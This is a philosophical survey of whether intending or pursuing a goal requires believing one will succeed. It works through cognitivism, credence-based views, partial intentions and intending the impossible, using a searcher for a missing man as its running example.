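# Whether pursuing a goal requires believing, or giving any credence to, its success

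## The question, with one example and the terms it needs

People often work towards ends they have little hope of reaching. Philosophers of mind and action ask whether someone who acts for the sake of an end must believe that she will reach it, or at least give it some chance, or whether a habit, an emotion or a loyalty can direct what she does without any such opinion. Most of the published argument concerns intention in particular. It goes back at least to the 1950s, when Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire wrote about intention and the knowledge people have of what they are doing. In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri reported that philosophers still disagreed about whether a person can intend an outcome that she believes to be impossible.

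Suppose that a man has gone missing and a woman is looking for him. She telephones hospitals, puts up posters at the railway station, and every Saturday walks the streets where he was last seen, showing his photograph to strangers. She could do all of this with different attitudes to success. In one version, she expects to find him. In another, she thinks she probably won't, but doesn't rule it out. In a third, she has never considered her chances and has no opinion about them, not even a tacit one. In a fourth, she is certain she won't find him, because she believes that he drowned and that nobody could find him now. In a fifth, her opinion about success, whatever it is, plays no part in why she searches. She goes out on Saturdays because she always has, or because staying at home would feel like deserting him.

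From across the street nobody could tell these women apart. The dispute is about which of them has finding him as a goal.

### Wanting, intending and trying

A goal, or end, is the state of affairs or activity for the sake of which someone acts. The definition includes activities because they can change how we classify a case. The loyal searcher is an example of someone pursuing an end without believing in success only if she still walks in order to find the man. If her end is instead to keep faith with him by looking for him, she achieves it every Saturday.

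She wants him found, as do neighbours who stay at home. Philosophers mostly agree that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), at least in a thin motivational sense that allows for reluctance. A woman who searches purely from duty wants to find him in this sense, even if she has no appetite for the search. Wanting to do something does not entail intending to do it, because an intention is also a commitment to a plan of action. Michael Bratman, in his planning theory of 1987, describes intentions as attitudes that control conduct, that people tend to keep without reconsidering, and that feed further reasoning about means. Once the searcher has settled on finding him, she works out which district to search next without reconsidering every morning whether to look, and she turns down a job abroad because it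 would conflict with the search.

To try is to undertake something as a way of bringing about an end, whether or not the end comes about. Ludwig (2021), in *Let me go and try*, treats "she tried to find him" as short for "she did something with the intention of finding him", so trying is not a special kind of episode. If this is right, trying seems to require whatever belief intending requires. Bratman offers a way to resist this inference by treating the phrase "with the intention of" as ambiguous. Sometimes it ascribes a full intention, and sometimes only a guiding desire, which he calls endeavouring. His example is a person who attempts two things that she knows she cannot both do, hoping to succeed at one.

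So a philosopher can put a demanding belief condition on intention and still allow that the doubting searcher pursues the goal of finding him. Much of the literature is about intending, and its results apply to pursuing a goal only with a further premise about how the two relate.

### Belief and degrees of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) records the use of "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case. This attitude needs no conscious reflection. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that someone has it. Representationalists hold that the searcher must have the thought that she will find him stored in a form she can use in reasoning. Dispositionalists hold that believing she will find him consists in being disposed to act as though she will, by saying yes if asked, showing surprise if she fails, and relying on success in her other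 plans.

On a dispositionalist view, the Saturday walks alone don't show that she believes she will find him, because they are only a small part of acting as though she will. Someone who believed it would also tend to keep his room ready, ask his employer to hold his job, and be surprised by another Saturday without finding him. If she searches but shows none of these signs, she has little of the disposition. One of the stock objections to dispositionalism also applies here. What people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe, so the same walk can come from confidence and mild concern, or from near despair and great love.

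Disbelief is taking something to be false. Many philosophers treat disbelieving that she will find him as believing that she won't. Lord, in *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic*, mentions one reason to distinguish the two, which is that someone might then disbelieve something without knowing how to use negation. Lord describes suspended judgement as a principled neutrality, in which the searcher considers the matter and takes neither side. The woman who has never considered her chances has not suspended judgement. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, an exchange of essays between Clarke and Staffel (2022), Julia Staffel allows that having no opinion at all may need its own category.

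These attitudes are too coarse to describe the doubter. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1, and hers might be 0.1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1920s and 1930s. Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He denied that it was a feeling, since people feel little about what they take for granted. De Finetti measured it by bets. Someone with a credence of 0.1 regards ten pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if the proposition is true. A person can have a credence without having a number in mind. Staffel treats the number as a model of a graded mental state. Where that state is vague, a range (say 0.05 to 0.3) may describe it better, and the credence is then called imprecise.

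With credences in hand, one can explain the doubter's search without saying that she believes in success. Let *p*₁ be her credence that she will find him if she searches and *p*₀ her credence that she will find him if she does not. Let *V* be what finding him is worth to her and *C* the cost of the search. Searching has the higher expected value when *p*₁*V* − *C* is greater than *p*₀*V*, which is to say when

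(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*.

If *p*₁ is 0.01, *p*₀ is 0, *V* is 1,000 and *C* is 5, the left side is 10, which exceeds *C*, so she should go even though she is 99 per cent sure of coming home alone. If *p*₁ is also 0, the left side is 0, however large a finite value she sets on finding him. So this calculation is not what moves the woman who thinks he drowned, at least if finding him is all that she counts as a gain. The woman with no view has no *p*₁ to put in, which is different from having a *p*₁ of 0.

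Philosophers disagree about how belief and credence are related. For Staffel, to believe something outright is to treat it as true in one's reasoning, which differs from thinking it likely. If one person holds six of the ten tickets in a lottery and another holds four, the first is more likely to win, but before the draw Staffel would not treat it as true of either person that they will win. Similarly, a searcher who gives failure a credence of 0.9 may still not believe that she will fail. On a view that identifies belief with high enough credence, she does believe it.

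### Success and means

Belief in success is the belief that one will achieve the goal. Means belief is the belief that an action is of a kind that can bring the goal about, at least in some circumstances. The woman who thinks the man drowned can have means belief without belief in success, because she can know that people find the missing with posters and photographs but think these will fail with him. Someone can also believe in success without having means belief about what she is doing. She might be sure of meeting him by Friday and water her plants in the meantime, without thinking that watering them will lead her to him.

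Something has to tie an action to its end. Fred Adams pressed this point against Ludwig, who holds that one can intend what one believes to be impossible. Adams objected that, if Ludwig were right, it seems someone could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing the abstract of a paper. In *Trying the Impossible* (1995), Ludwig grants that this would be absurd and sets out to answer the objection. Adams himself denied that anyone can try to do what she believes to be impossible. Requiring a means belief would also rule out the typing case, since hardly anyone thinks typing is the kind of thing that carries people across oceans, but it would not require any belief in success.

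### Possible, rational, or fair to attribute

"Can she be searching for him if she doesn't believe she will find him?" combines several questions. One is whether it is possible to intend or pursue a goal without believing that one will achieve it. Another is whether doing so is rational. When a friend tells the woman who thinks he drowned that her search makes no sense, the friend is criticising her rationality, and the criticism presupposes that she is searching for him. Bratman's requirement that a person's intentions be consistent with her beliefs is a requirement of rationality, so someone who violates it may be irrational but still have the intention.

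An onlooker may attribute an intention to an agent. Buckwalter and colleagues told participants about Sabrina, a physicist who believes that a mathematical proof is impossible to solve and announces that she will solve it anyway. When the options were that she "does intend" or "does not intend" to solve it, 62 of 66 people chose the intention. Another group was given the same story but had to choose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", and 32 of 69 chose the intention, no different from chance. The researchers suspected that people were giving Sabrina the benefit of the doubt, and when a further experiment included stronger evidence from her behaviour, people again attributed the intention to her. An onlooker may also attribute goals purely to predict what an agent will do, as in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which leaves open what is going on inside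 the agent.

### The proposed conditions, from strongest to weakest

On the question of possibility, philosophers have defended most of the answers that logic allows, as Roughley, in *Intention, Belief and the Irreducibility Thesis*, observes. In terms of the searcher, and running roughly from the most demanding to the least, someone who intends to find the man must meet one of these conditions:

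1. She believes that she will find him.
2. She does not believe that she will fail to find him.
3. She believes that she can find him.
4. She believes that her intending to find him makes it likelier that she will.
5. She believes that the chance of her finding him is above zero.
6. There is no condition: she may have any belief about success, or none.

Paul Grice, Gilbert Harman and Wayne Davis all hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. The Stanford entry on intention lists Robert Audi with them, but Buckwalter and colleagues read him as requiring only a belief that the action is probable. Bratman, Alfred Mele and Myles Brand prefer negative conditions. As Buckwalter and colleagues summarize it, Mele's is a little stricter than the one listed, since it excludes even the belief that one will *probably* fail. Adams and Brian O'Shaughnessy require a belief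 that success is possible, which Christopher Peacocke weakens to a belief that it *may* be possible. Kieran Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident than she would otherwise be. This is similar to the condition about raising the chance, except that the condition concerns what she believes the intention does to the outcome rather than what it does to her confidence.

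The table below shows how the searchers fare. It has no column for the woman who goes out from habit or loyalty, because she could have any of these attitudes.

| Condition | Expects to find him | Doubts it | Has no view | Certain she won't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes she will | yes | no | no | no |
| Does not believe she will fail | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Believes she can | yes | yes | no | no |
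| Believes her intention raises the chance | if she thinks it helps | if she thinks it helps | no | no |
| Believes the chance is above zero | yes | yes | no | no |

Not every item in the numbered list entails the next. If she believes that she will find him, and does not contradict herself, then she does not believe that she will fail. Her belief also commits her to thinking that success is possible and that its chance is above zero. It does not commit her to thinking that her intention helps, because she may expect the man to cross her path whatever she intends. Believing that her intention helps does commit her to a chance above zero, because the chance with the intention must then be greater than the chance without it, which cannot be less than zero.

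"Can" is ambiguous. If it means only that success is possible, it is almost the same as saying that success has a chance above zero. The two differ in an infinite lottery, where a ticket could win even though its probability of winning is zero. If "can" means that she has the ability to succeed, neither belief entails the other. Someone who buys a lottery ticket has a chance of winning but no ability to win. A man who knows how forgetful he is may be able to post his bills on the way to work and still be sure that he won't.

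The negative condition stands to one side of the positive ones. The woman with no view meets it by having no opinion, and she meets none of the others. Conversely, a woman who believes outright that she will fail, and who still allows one chance in a thousand, meets the condition about chance and breaks the negative one. (This supposes that outright belief can live with a small remaining doubt, which not every theory of belief permits.)

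Roughley argues that intention has only an "extremely weak negative" belief condition, which is that the agent must not believe the action is impossible for them. This is weaker than any of the first five conditions, and anyone with consistent beliefs who meets one of those meets this one too. The doubter and the woman with no view both meet it, so only the woman who believes that nobody could find him now fails it. Saying that she too intends to find him means dropping belief conditions altogether, as Irving Thalberg did in 1962 and Ludwig in 1992.

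## Whether intending an end requires believing one will reach it

Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something is, or at least entails, believing that one will do it. If it is true, a woman who spends every Saturday looking for someone, but puts her chance of finding him at 10 per cent, does not intend to find him. That sounds wrong, and cognitivists have to explain it away. They think this is worth doing because the view would explain how people announce, form and plan around their intentions, and why conflicting intentions are irrational.

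The boldest cognitivists say that an intention to do something is a belief that one will do it. In *Intending is Believing* (2018), Marušić and Schwenkler take an example from Anscombe, a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". She is making a prediction if she says it because she hasn't studied, but she has decided to fail if she says it because failing will impress someone she is in love with. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that she believes the same thing either way and only her grounds differ. On their view, the belief is an intention when its grounds are considerations that make the action look worthwhile.

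A natural objection is that beliefs should be based on evidence, and a wish to impress someone is no evidence that one will fail. They reply with David Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. As long as the result is up to the student, the evidence can't settle what it will be, because the result depends on what she decides. The condition that the result be up to the agent matters a good deal for the searcher, who can decide whether to go out on Saturday but not whether the man is on any of the streets she walks.

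Marušić and Schwenkler start each argument from a familiar fact about intentions and say that cognitivism explains it best. They don't claim to prove their view, and a critic can either dispute the fact or explain it another way.

### Saying "I will"

A man who says "I'm going to Peter's party" normally announces an intention. He also asserts that he will go, and people express beliefs by making assertions. Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that the sentence can express both an intention and a belief because the two are the same state. Velleman adds that "I am going to the party, but I don't believe I will" sounds absurd in the same way as "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", an example of Moore's paradox.

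Paul Grice had made a similar case in 1971 with an imaginary conversation, which Levy reproduces in *Why Cognitivism?*. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. His friend says he'll enjoy it, and the man answers that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. The friend protests that the man should have said he intended to go if he was not in prison.

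The friend has a fair complaint, but it may be either that the man said something false, because he doesn't really intend to go, or that he told the truth and left out something any listener would want to know. Donald Davidson suggested in 1978 that the belief that one will act may be implied by saying so, rather than by intending to act. Someone who says "I will do it" leads his hearers to think he believes he will. If he keeps his doubts to himself, he has misled them, but he may still intend to do it.

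Davidson's example is a man who writes on a stack of paper and carbon sheets, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He doubts that the impression is reaching the bottom of the stack, so he doesn't believe that he is making ten copies. If all ten come out legible, he made them intentionally, since that was why he pressed hard. Davidson was discussing what people know about the actions they are performing. Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, applies the example to future actions. Before he sits down, the same man can intend to make ten copies without believing that he will succeed.

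Marušić and Schwenkler reply that if "I will" expresses only a belief, Davidson leaves people such as the copier with no way to put their intentions into words. Levy points out that people often say "I intend to", frequently to signal that they aren't confident. Levy also uses Moore's paradox as a test. "It's raining, but I don't believe it is" is as absurd to think as it is to say. If intending entailed believing, it should be just as absurd to decide on something without believing that one will do it. That isn't obvious, since nothing sounds wrong with "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it".

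The argument also needs "I will" to be the natural expression of every intention, but the exceptions are the intentions people doubt they will carry out, which are the ones in dispute. Brunero observes in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* (2014) that a golfer facing a difficult putt naturally says "I'm going to try" rather than "I'm going to make it".

*Uncertainty and Intention* (Lennertz 2023) explains differently how "I will go to the store today" expresses both a belief and an intention. When someone says this after the eggs have run out, she directly expresses a belief, and her roommate infers the intention by asking why she believes it. She wants eggs and going is under her control, so presumably she has decided to go. She can cancel the suggestion that she intends to go by adding that a friend will drag her there against her will, but she cannot cancel the belief without taking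 back what she said. A habitual sleepwalker can use the same sentence to predict where he will end up. On this account, saying the sentence honestly requires the belief, as Davidson suspected, and a person who can't honestly say it may still have the intention.

In Lennertz's next example, the eggs have run out again on a busy Friday, and the speaker says "I will probably go to the store today". This expresses high confidence, not belief. Yet she seems to have some sort of intention, because if she needs her car to get to the store, it would be a lapse to lend it to a friend for the day. Lennertz argues that there are two plausible accounts of her state. She may have an ordinary intention without believing that she'll go, in which case cognitivism is false. Or she may have a partial intention, which does not commit her to going. A cognitivist can choose the second account, but must then give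 up the claim that intending always brings commitment, which most philosophers, including cognitivists, have thought central to intention.

### Deciding what will happen

Marušić and Schwenkler give the example of Daniel, whose friend asks whether he'll be at a wedding. He thinks about whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he owes it to the couple, rather than looking up how many weddings he has attended. When he has finished, he can tell her whether he'll be there. They say the simplest explanation is that deciding to go and coming to believe that he will go are the same thing.

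Sarah Paul suggests instead that Daniel first decides to go, and then infers that he will from how reliably he does what he decides. Most people would usually make this inference too easily to notice it. It is easier to notice in Michael Bratman's case of a cyclist who decides to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go on autopilot and ride straight past. If someone asks him whether he'll stop, he has to think about his record even though he has already decided to, which favours Paul's view that the decision and the belief are separate steps.

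Gilbert Harman gave a tighter argument in 1976, and Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, sets out the steps that Harman left implicit. Applied to the searcher, they run as follows:

1. She intends to find him only if she believes that, if she intends to find him, she will.
2. If she intends to find him, she believes that she intends to.
3. So if she intends to find him, she has both of these beliefs.
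4. So she believes that she will find him.

The last step assumes that she puts the two beliefs together, which people usually do. The argument depends mostly on its opening premise, that one can intend only what one takes one's intention to settle. Harman supports this premise with games. He says a player wins at chess intentionally only if she knows she can win if she chooses. Velleman's examples also support it. An unskilled marksman can fire at a target in order to hit it, but he can't have decided to hit it, because his decision doesn't settle whether he will. An applicant can aim at a research fellowship, but probably can't intend to get it.

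The carbon copier is a counterexample to this premise if he intends what he brings about intentionally. Alonso gives a more everyday example, in which he imagines inviting Maria, who is very indecisive, to a tango party, and she says she'll think about it. He has no idea what she will decide, so he doesn't believe that his intention settles whether they dance. It still seems possible for him to intend that they dance.

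The searcher clearly doesn't satisfy the premise, since she thinks she probably won't find him even if she intends to. Velleman would presumably say that she has the goal of finding him without intending to find him, just as the marksman and the applicant have goals without the matching intentions.

### Planning around an intention

Marušić and Schwenkler discuss Petra, who intends to be in Paris in February and so arranges to meet friends there and books a cycling tour to Versailles. They find her planning easy to understand if she believes she'll be in Paris, and puzzling if she regards it as an open question. Velleman asks why anyone else should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he is agnostic about whether he'll be there.

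Levy answers that other people base their plans on what he tells them. If he says he will be in Chicago and keeps his doubts to himself, they will count on him, whether or not intending entails believing. Brunero notes that their plans depend on what they believe about his trip, while cognitivism is a claim about what he believes. Brunero also doubts that coordinating with an intention always means assuming it will succeed. When a basketball player shoots, a teammate who knows she intends to score moves into position for the rebound. If he assumed she would score, he would run back to defend. The shooter may go for the rebound too. A searcher who orders next month's posters does something similar, since she plans around her intention on the supposition that it hasn't yet succeeded.

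Some planning does take success for granted. Alonso intends to visit New York next weekend, and on the assumption that he'll be there he arranges to have dinner with a friend. Cognitivists can say that this assumption is the belief that comes with the intention, so it is there whenever he needs it. A critic has to say what plays this role when the belief is missing, and what ensures that it will be available. Levy suggests that the belief that one might be there, or that there is a reasonable chance of it, is enough for tentative plans. This fits how people plan, since they do commit less firmly when they are less confident. In Marušić and Schwenkler's own example, when Petra worries about an airline strike she won't make a hotel reservation that she can't cancel. But the cautious planner and the confident one may both intend to go, so the difference in their plans doesn't show that only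 one of them has the intention.

### Where the norms on intentions come from

It isn't irrational to want a cigarette for the pleasure of it and also to want not to have one for the sake of one's health. It is irrational to intend to smoke it and to intend not to. Harman, Velleman and Kieran Setiya trace this difference to belief. Brunero, who thinks they are mistaken, sets out the reasoning with a traveller who intends to fly to New York this afternoon and also to San Francisco, knowing that she can't do both:

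1. Intending to do something involves believing that one will do it.
2. So she believes that she will fly to New York, that she will fly to San Francisco, and that she won't do both.
3. These beliefs are inconsistent, and it is irrational to have inconsistent beliefs.

On this account, her intentions are faulty because the beliefs that come with them are faulty. Cognitivists apply the same idea to means. Suppose she intends only to go to New York, believes she'll get there only if she intends to buy a ticket, and doesn't intend to buy one. She believes she'll get there, so her beliefs commit her to thinking that she intends to buy a ticket, which is false. To complete the argument, cognitivists must show that this false belief about her own mind is irrational and not just mistaken. Setiya has tried to show this, but Bratman and Brunero think he hasn't succeeded.

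Brunero's main objection concerns a man who sets out to lift a log on his porch, with no opinion about whether he'll manage. He thinks he will lift it only if he bends his knees, but he doesn't intend to bend them. This is a clear failure of means-end reasoning. But he doesn't believe that he'll lift the log, so the cognitivist derivation doesn't apply to him. A cognitivist may say, following a suggestion of Harman's, that he intends only to *try* to lift the log. Then there is no failure, because he can try with straight legs. Velleman says instead that "intend" has two senses, one for outcomes the agent regards as settled and one for outcomes she is pursuing, and that only the first involves belief. The man can still be criticised, because he is neglecting the means to an outcome he is pursuing. Brunero's objection seems the most damaging one to the argument from norms, since it works whichever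 way we use "intend". If the searcher thinks that she'll find the man only by showing people his photograph, and chooses to leave it at home, she is making the same mistake whether she is 10 or 90 per cent confident of finding him.

Velleman asks why an agnostic's intentions should have to be consistent. If the agnostic intends to be in Chicago on Tuesday but isn't sure he will be, Velleman sees no obvious reason why he shouldn't also plan dinner near home that evening. Brunero answers that booking a local table in case the trip falls through is a backup plan, which doesn't conflict with the intention to go. Confident people make backup plans too, like a golfer who believes he'll clear the pond but still carries a spare ball.

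Brunero uses an example to show that a consistency norm can exist without belief in success. A farmer grows five kinds of fruit and takes four of them, picked at random, to market each day, so each fruit has a four in five chance of being there. Suppose that intending to buy something requires only believing that one is more likely than not to buy it. A shopper can truly and consistently believe this of each of the five fruits. But if she intends to buy all five, knowing that only four will be on the stall, she is irrational, and the fault doesn't lie in her beliefs about her chances. Brunero doesn't say where the norm comes from. One candidate is Bratman's suggestion that intentions aim at coordinated control of action, much as beliefs aim at truth. Cognitivists have a worked-out explanation of the norm, which most of their critics lack, but it covers only people who expect to succeed.

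Jay Wallace tried to extend it by starting from the belief that success is *possible*, which the searcher has. On his account, the traveller without a ticket believes that it is possible for her to get to New York, that this is possible only if she intends to buy a ticket, and that she doesn't intend to buy one. Those beliefs conflict. But Brunero thinks Wallace may have misstated the second. Perhaps she believes that she can't get to New York *without* intending to buy a ticket, which doesn't conflict with the others. Similarly, a man who isn't going to Tennessee may still be able to go to Nashville, though he can't go there without going to Tennessee. Brunero works out a version that avoids the problem, then argues that even if beliefs conflict whenever intentions and means do, it doesn't follow that the conflict of beliefs explains what is wrong.

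### Belief beside the intention

Some philosophers keep only part of cognitivism. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* (2020), keeps the claim that intending entails believing but drops the claim that an intention is a belief, or even contains one. He compares this to the way a planet must orbit a star even though the star is not part of the planet.

Clark argues that intending is more than believing, partly because if someone intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic, we would call his intention unfulfilled but not false. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, replies that we would say the man was mistaken in thinking he'd sleep in the parlour, and that "a false intention" sounds odd because intentions don't rest on evidence. He takes more seriously a case that Clark borrows from Paul. Anna reflects on what her love affair is doing to her children and her reputation,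 and makes up her mind to end it. Given her passion for the man and her loathing of her husband, she was never really going to. Clark says that she believes she'll end it but doesn't intend to, so intending must involve more than that belief.

On Clark's account, the doubtful searcher still doesn't intend to find the man, because she doesn't believe that she will. His argument for requiring this belief starts from people who have no idea what they are about to do. A woman who is about to open a door, and doesn't know that there is a cat behind it, doesn't intend to let the cat out. But she lacks much more than a belief in success, since letting the cat out hasn't crossed her mind, while the searcher thinks about finding the man all week. If intending an outcome requires only thinking of it as something one's action might bring about, that is enough to explain why the woman doesn't intend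 to let the cat out.

### Partial intentions

Marušić and Schwenkler say that people who seem to intend what they don't believe they'll do have only a partial intention, accompanied by a partial belief. They distinguish two ways an intention can be partial. Annie says she intends to go to the party but may end up watching Netflix. Her intention is weak because she hasn't quite made up her mind. Petra has made up her mind to fly to Paris, but what she intends includes conditions, such as that the airline isn't on strike. They treat a basketball player's free throw in the same way as Petra's case. He intends to score provided that he doesn't shoot wrongly, and he believes he'll score on the same condition.

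On this account the searcher, unlike Annie, has a firm and conditional intention. She intends to find the man provided that he is still in the city, that somebody recognises the photograph, and so on, and she believes that she'll find him if all these conditions are met. Her intention still involves a belief, but that belief implies almost nothing about whether she'll succeed. Someone who gives herself one chance in a million can also believe that she'll succeed if everything she needs to happen does happen. Such a belief is close to a means belief, which a philosopher could require of her without being a cognitivist.

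In a 2008 paper, Richard Holton developed a different notion of partial intention, which Levy describes as involving a tentative plan with other plans to fall back on. Holton gives up the idea that coordination needs outright belief, but he still gives partial intentions a role in coordinating what people do, and notes that it helps if people tell one another about their doubts. His notion would fit a man who writes to three old addresses in the hope that one letter reaches his brother, but not a searcher who has turned down a job abroad and has no other plan. She has little confidence, but her commitment isn't tentative. Lennertz's second account fits her even less, because the partial intention it describes doesn't commit a person to acting.

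### How much confidence?

Perhaps intending requires some confidence in success, though less than belief. Alonso calls this view partial doxasticism and attributes versions of it to David Pears and Setiya. Pears holds that a person who intends to do something must believe that her intention gives her some probability of doing it. He sets the minimum probability just above zero, because a climber can intend to reach the top of Everest while thinking it extremely difficult.

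The searcher, with a credence of 0.1, passes Pears's test. She also passes Setiya's if intending to find him has made her more confident, say by raising her credence from 0.02. She fails the stricter versions Alonso considers, which set the threshold at 0.5, or at 0.33, where some philosophers take suspended judgement to begin. She also fails Audi's condition, which Brunero takes to be a belief that success is more likely than not. Brunero shows how odd this condition is with three bad free-throw shooters. Shaquille O'Neal made 53 per cent of his free throws, Wilt Chamberlain 51 per cent and Ben Wallace 42 per cent. By Audi's condition, if they knew these figures, O'Neal and Chamberlain intended to score and Wallace only hoped to, though all three did the same thing at the line. Raising or lowering the threshold would create the same problem for different players.

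Pears's version avoids this problem, but Alonso identifies others. A searcher who gives success a credence of 0.1 should give failure 0.9. If so high a credence amounts to belief, Pears allows her to intend to succeed while believing that she will fail, which cognitivism had ruled out. Pears's version also loses cognitivism's explanation of planning. Suppose that Alonso's credence that he'll be in New York next weekend is 0.4. Other things being equal, he will be readier to plan on staying at home and mending the garage door than on having dinner in New York. If he arranges the dinner anyway, he does so because he cares more about seeing his friend, so his confidence alone doesn't explain why he can plan around the trip. The derivation of the norms on intentions also fails, because it began from outright belief. One could start from norms on credences instead, but Alonso doubts that they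 would always yield the same results.

### Relying on success

Alonso proposes replacing belief with reliance. To rely on something is to be disposed to reason, plan and act on the basis of it. A climber can rely on a rope to hold him while wondering whether it will. A mathematician can rely on a proposition she thinks is false, in order to derive a contradiction from it. Beliefs are correct when they are true, but for Alonso reliance is correct when it guides a person's reasoning in a way that serves her ends.

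If we replace belief with reliance in Harman's opening premise, the searcher intends to find the man only if she relies on her intention to lead her to him. It no longer follows that she believes she'll find him. Alonso keeps the idea that intentions settle things and provide fixed points for planning, but drops the requirement that those fixed points be beliefs. This fits the searcher rather well. She takes finding the man for granted when she plans what to say to him, but not when she decides whether to keep paying his rent.

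It is less clear what this condition rules out, because there is more than one kind of reliance. The climber will stop relying on the rope if he learns that it is going to break, but the mathematician keeps relying on a claim she thinks is false. If intending requires the climber's kind of reliance, strong enough evidence that one will fail still counts against having the intention. If the mathematician's kind is enough, a person could be sure of failing and still meet the condition.

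### Not believing that one will fail

Bratman and Alfred Mele require only that the agent not believe she will fail. Alonso reports a case of Bratman's about a rescuer who is fully committed to saving someone and knows how hard it will be. She believes neither that she'll succeed nor that she'll fail, yet she seems to intend the rescue as much as anyone could. On this view, a person still can't consistently plan on an outcome she has ruled out, but the norms on intentions can't be derived from a belief that comes with each intention.

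Whether the searcher meets Bratman's condition depends on whether her credence of 0.9 in failure amounts to believing she'll fail. Even if it does, Bratman would call her irrational without denying that she has the intention. She clearly violates Mele's stricter condition, because she believes she'll *probably* fail. Oddly, that condition allows a woman who has never thought about her chances to intend to find the man. But once statistics on missing people convince her that she'll probably fail, she no longer intends it, even if she keeps searching exactly as before.

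### If intending needs the belief and trying does not

If the cognitivists are right about intention, and people can still try to do things they don't expect to achieve, then the searcher intends to walk the streets and show people the man's picture, which she fully expects to do. By doing this she tries to find him, but she doesn't intend to find him.

Harman would say that she intends to *try* to find him. That may be true, but her goal is to find him. If her goal were only to try, she would have achieved it as soon as she had shown the photograph to a few strangers, and she would have no reason to go home disappointed. She shows the photograph for the sake of finding him, which is enough to make finding him her goal. Velleman says much the same about the marksman and the fellowship applicant.

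Cognitivism implies a belief condition on pursuing goals only with the further premise that anyone who acts for the sake of an end intends that end. Ludwig's analysis of trying as acting with the intention of succeeding comes close to this premise. But the analysis and cognitivism together imply that the searcher isn't even trying to find the man, which is very hard to accept. A cognitivist can reject Ludwig's analysis, or say with Bratman that trying sometimes requires only a guiding desire. Someone who prefers to keep the analysis can reject cognitivism.

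Appealing to an intention to try doesn't resolve every doubtful case, though. The cyclist is worried that he'll forget to try to stop at the bookshop, not that he'll try and fail. As Holton remarks, nothing is keeping him out of the shop. But because he might forget, Levy points out, he doesn't believe that he'll try to stop either. If cognitivism is true without qualification, he doesn't intend even to try.

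Separating goals from intentions would also explain a difference in what we criticise people for. Someone who pursues a goal without expecting to reach it still has to take the means he thinks necessary, as in the case of the man with the log, but his goals don't have to be consistent in the way his intentions do. An applicant who can hold only one fellowship may sensibly apply for two, but she can't sensibly plan to hold both in the same year.

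## Pursuing what one believes to be impossible

The woman who believes the man drowned goes further than the doubter, because she thinks nobody could find him now. If she is still searching for him, a person can pursue a goal without even believing success is possible. McGinn, in *Trying*, thinks this can't happen. His example is jumping to the moon. Someone who believes this is impossible can't intend to do it, because intending something means having it as one's aim or plan, and McGinn holds that she can't try to do it either. But this is an unusual example, since it is hard to think of anything that would count as trying to jump there. Ludwig's cases in *Impossible Doings* (1992) are closer to ordinary life.

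### From "did it intentionally" to "intended it"

In one of Ludwig's cases, a man's car has broken down and is blocking his neighbour's. He believes that the battery is dead and the car can't start, but he turns the key to pacify his angry neighbour. If he is wrong about the battery and the car starts, it seems natural to say that he started it intentionally, since he was trying to start it and did so in the usual way. Ludwig's other cases include a basketball shot from half court, David's fight with Goliath, and a man called Abel who thinks he can't move his own arm.

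In his 1995 reply to Fred Adams, Ludwig gives a fuller example. An office worker who has never played softball believes that hitting a ball 50 metres is beyond him. A friend keeps telling him that he could do it if he tried. Fed up, he sets out to show her that he can't do it even when he tries as hard as he can. She throws him an easy ball, he takes a mighty swing, and the ball flies 55 metres. They repeat the trial and he does it consistently, so it was no accident. The argument then runs as follows:

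1. The office worker intentionally hit the ball more than 50 metres.
2. Anyone who does something intentionally intended to do it.
3. So he intended to hit the ball more than 50 metres.
4. When he swung, he believed that this was impossible for him.
5. So a person can intend to do what he believes to be impossible.

Michael Bratman calls the second step the Simple View. Someone who rejects the conclusion could dispute that step, deny that the first hit was intentional, or doubt that the office worker was as certain as he claimed.

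An obvious objection is that the office worker intended only to *try*. This objection didn't work for the doubtful searcher, who goes home disappointed after a day of trying. It is more plausible here, because the office worker will be pleased if the ball drops short and he has proved his point. Ludwig answers that the friend's challenge was about what the office worker can do when he tries, so only a real attempt would meet it. On Ludwig's analysis, attempting to hit the ball 50 metres involves intending to hit it 50 metres. If so, the office worker can't carry out his intention to try without also intending to succeed. But someone who thinks that a person can try to do something without intending to do it can agree that the office worker really tried, and still say that he didn't intend to succeed.

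### Why swing at all?

Another objection uses expected value. Let *S* be swinging the bat, *H* a home run, and *V*(*H*) what a home run is worth to the batter. Suppose for simplicity that he can't get a home run without swinging. The value of the swing as a means to a home run is then

*P*(*H* | *S*) × *V*(*H*),

which is the probability of a home run given the swing, multiplied by what the home run is worth. If he thinks a home run is impossible, *P*(*H* | *S*) = 0, and the product is 0 for any finite *V*(*H*). As a way of getting a home run, swinging is no better than standing still. The objector concludes that a sensible batter can't swing in order to hit a home run, so if he swings, he must be after something else.

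Ludwig replies that *H* keeps its value even when *P*(*H* | *S*) is 0, and that the batter can have other reasons to adopt a plan designed to reach it. Let *W* be winning an argument about what he is capable of, and *C* the cost of the effort. The value of swinging is now

*P*(*H* | *S*) × *V*(*H*) + *P*(*W* | *S*) × *V*(*W*) − *C*.

If *V*(*H*) is 100, *P*(*W* | *S*) is 0.9, *V*(*W*) is 10 and *C* is 2, the total is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so he should swing. Since only a real attempt would win the argument, he has reason to adopt a plan for hitting a home run. Ludwig grants that people usually try to do things because they might succeed, but he regards this as a pragmatic fact about the point of trying, not as part of the concept of trying.

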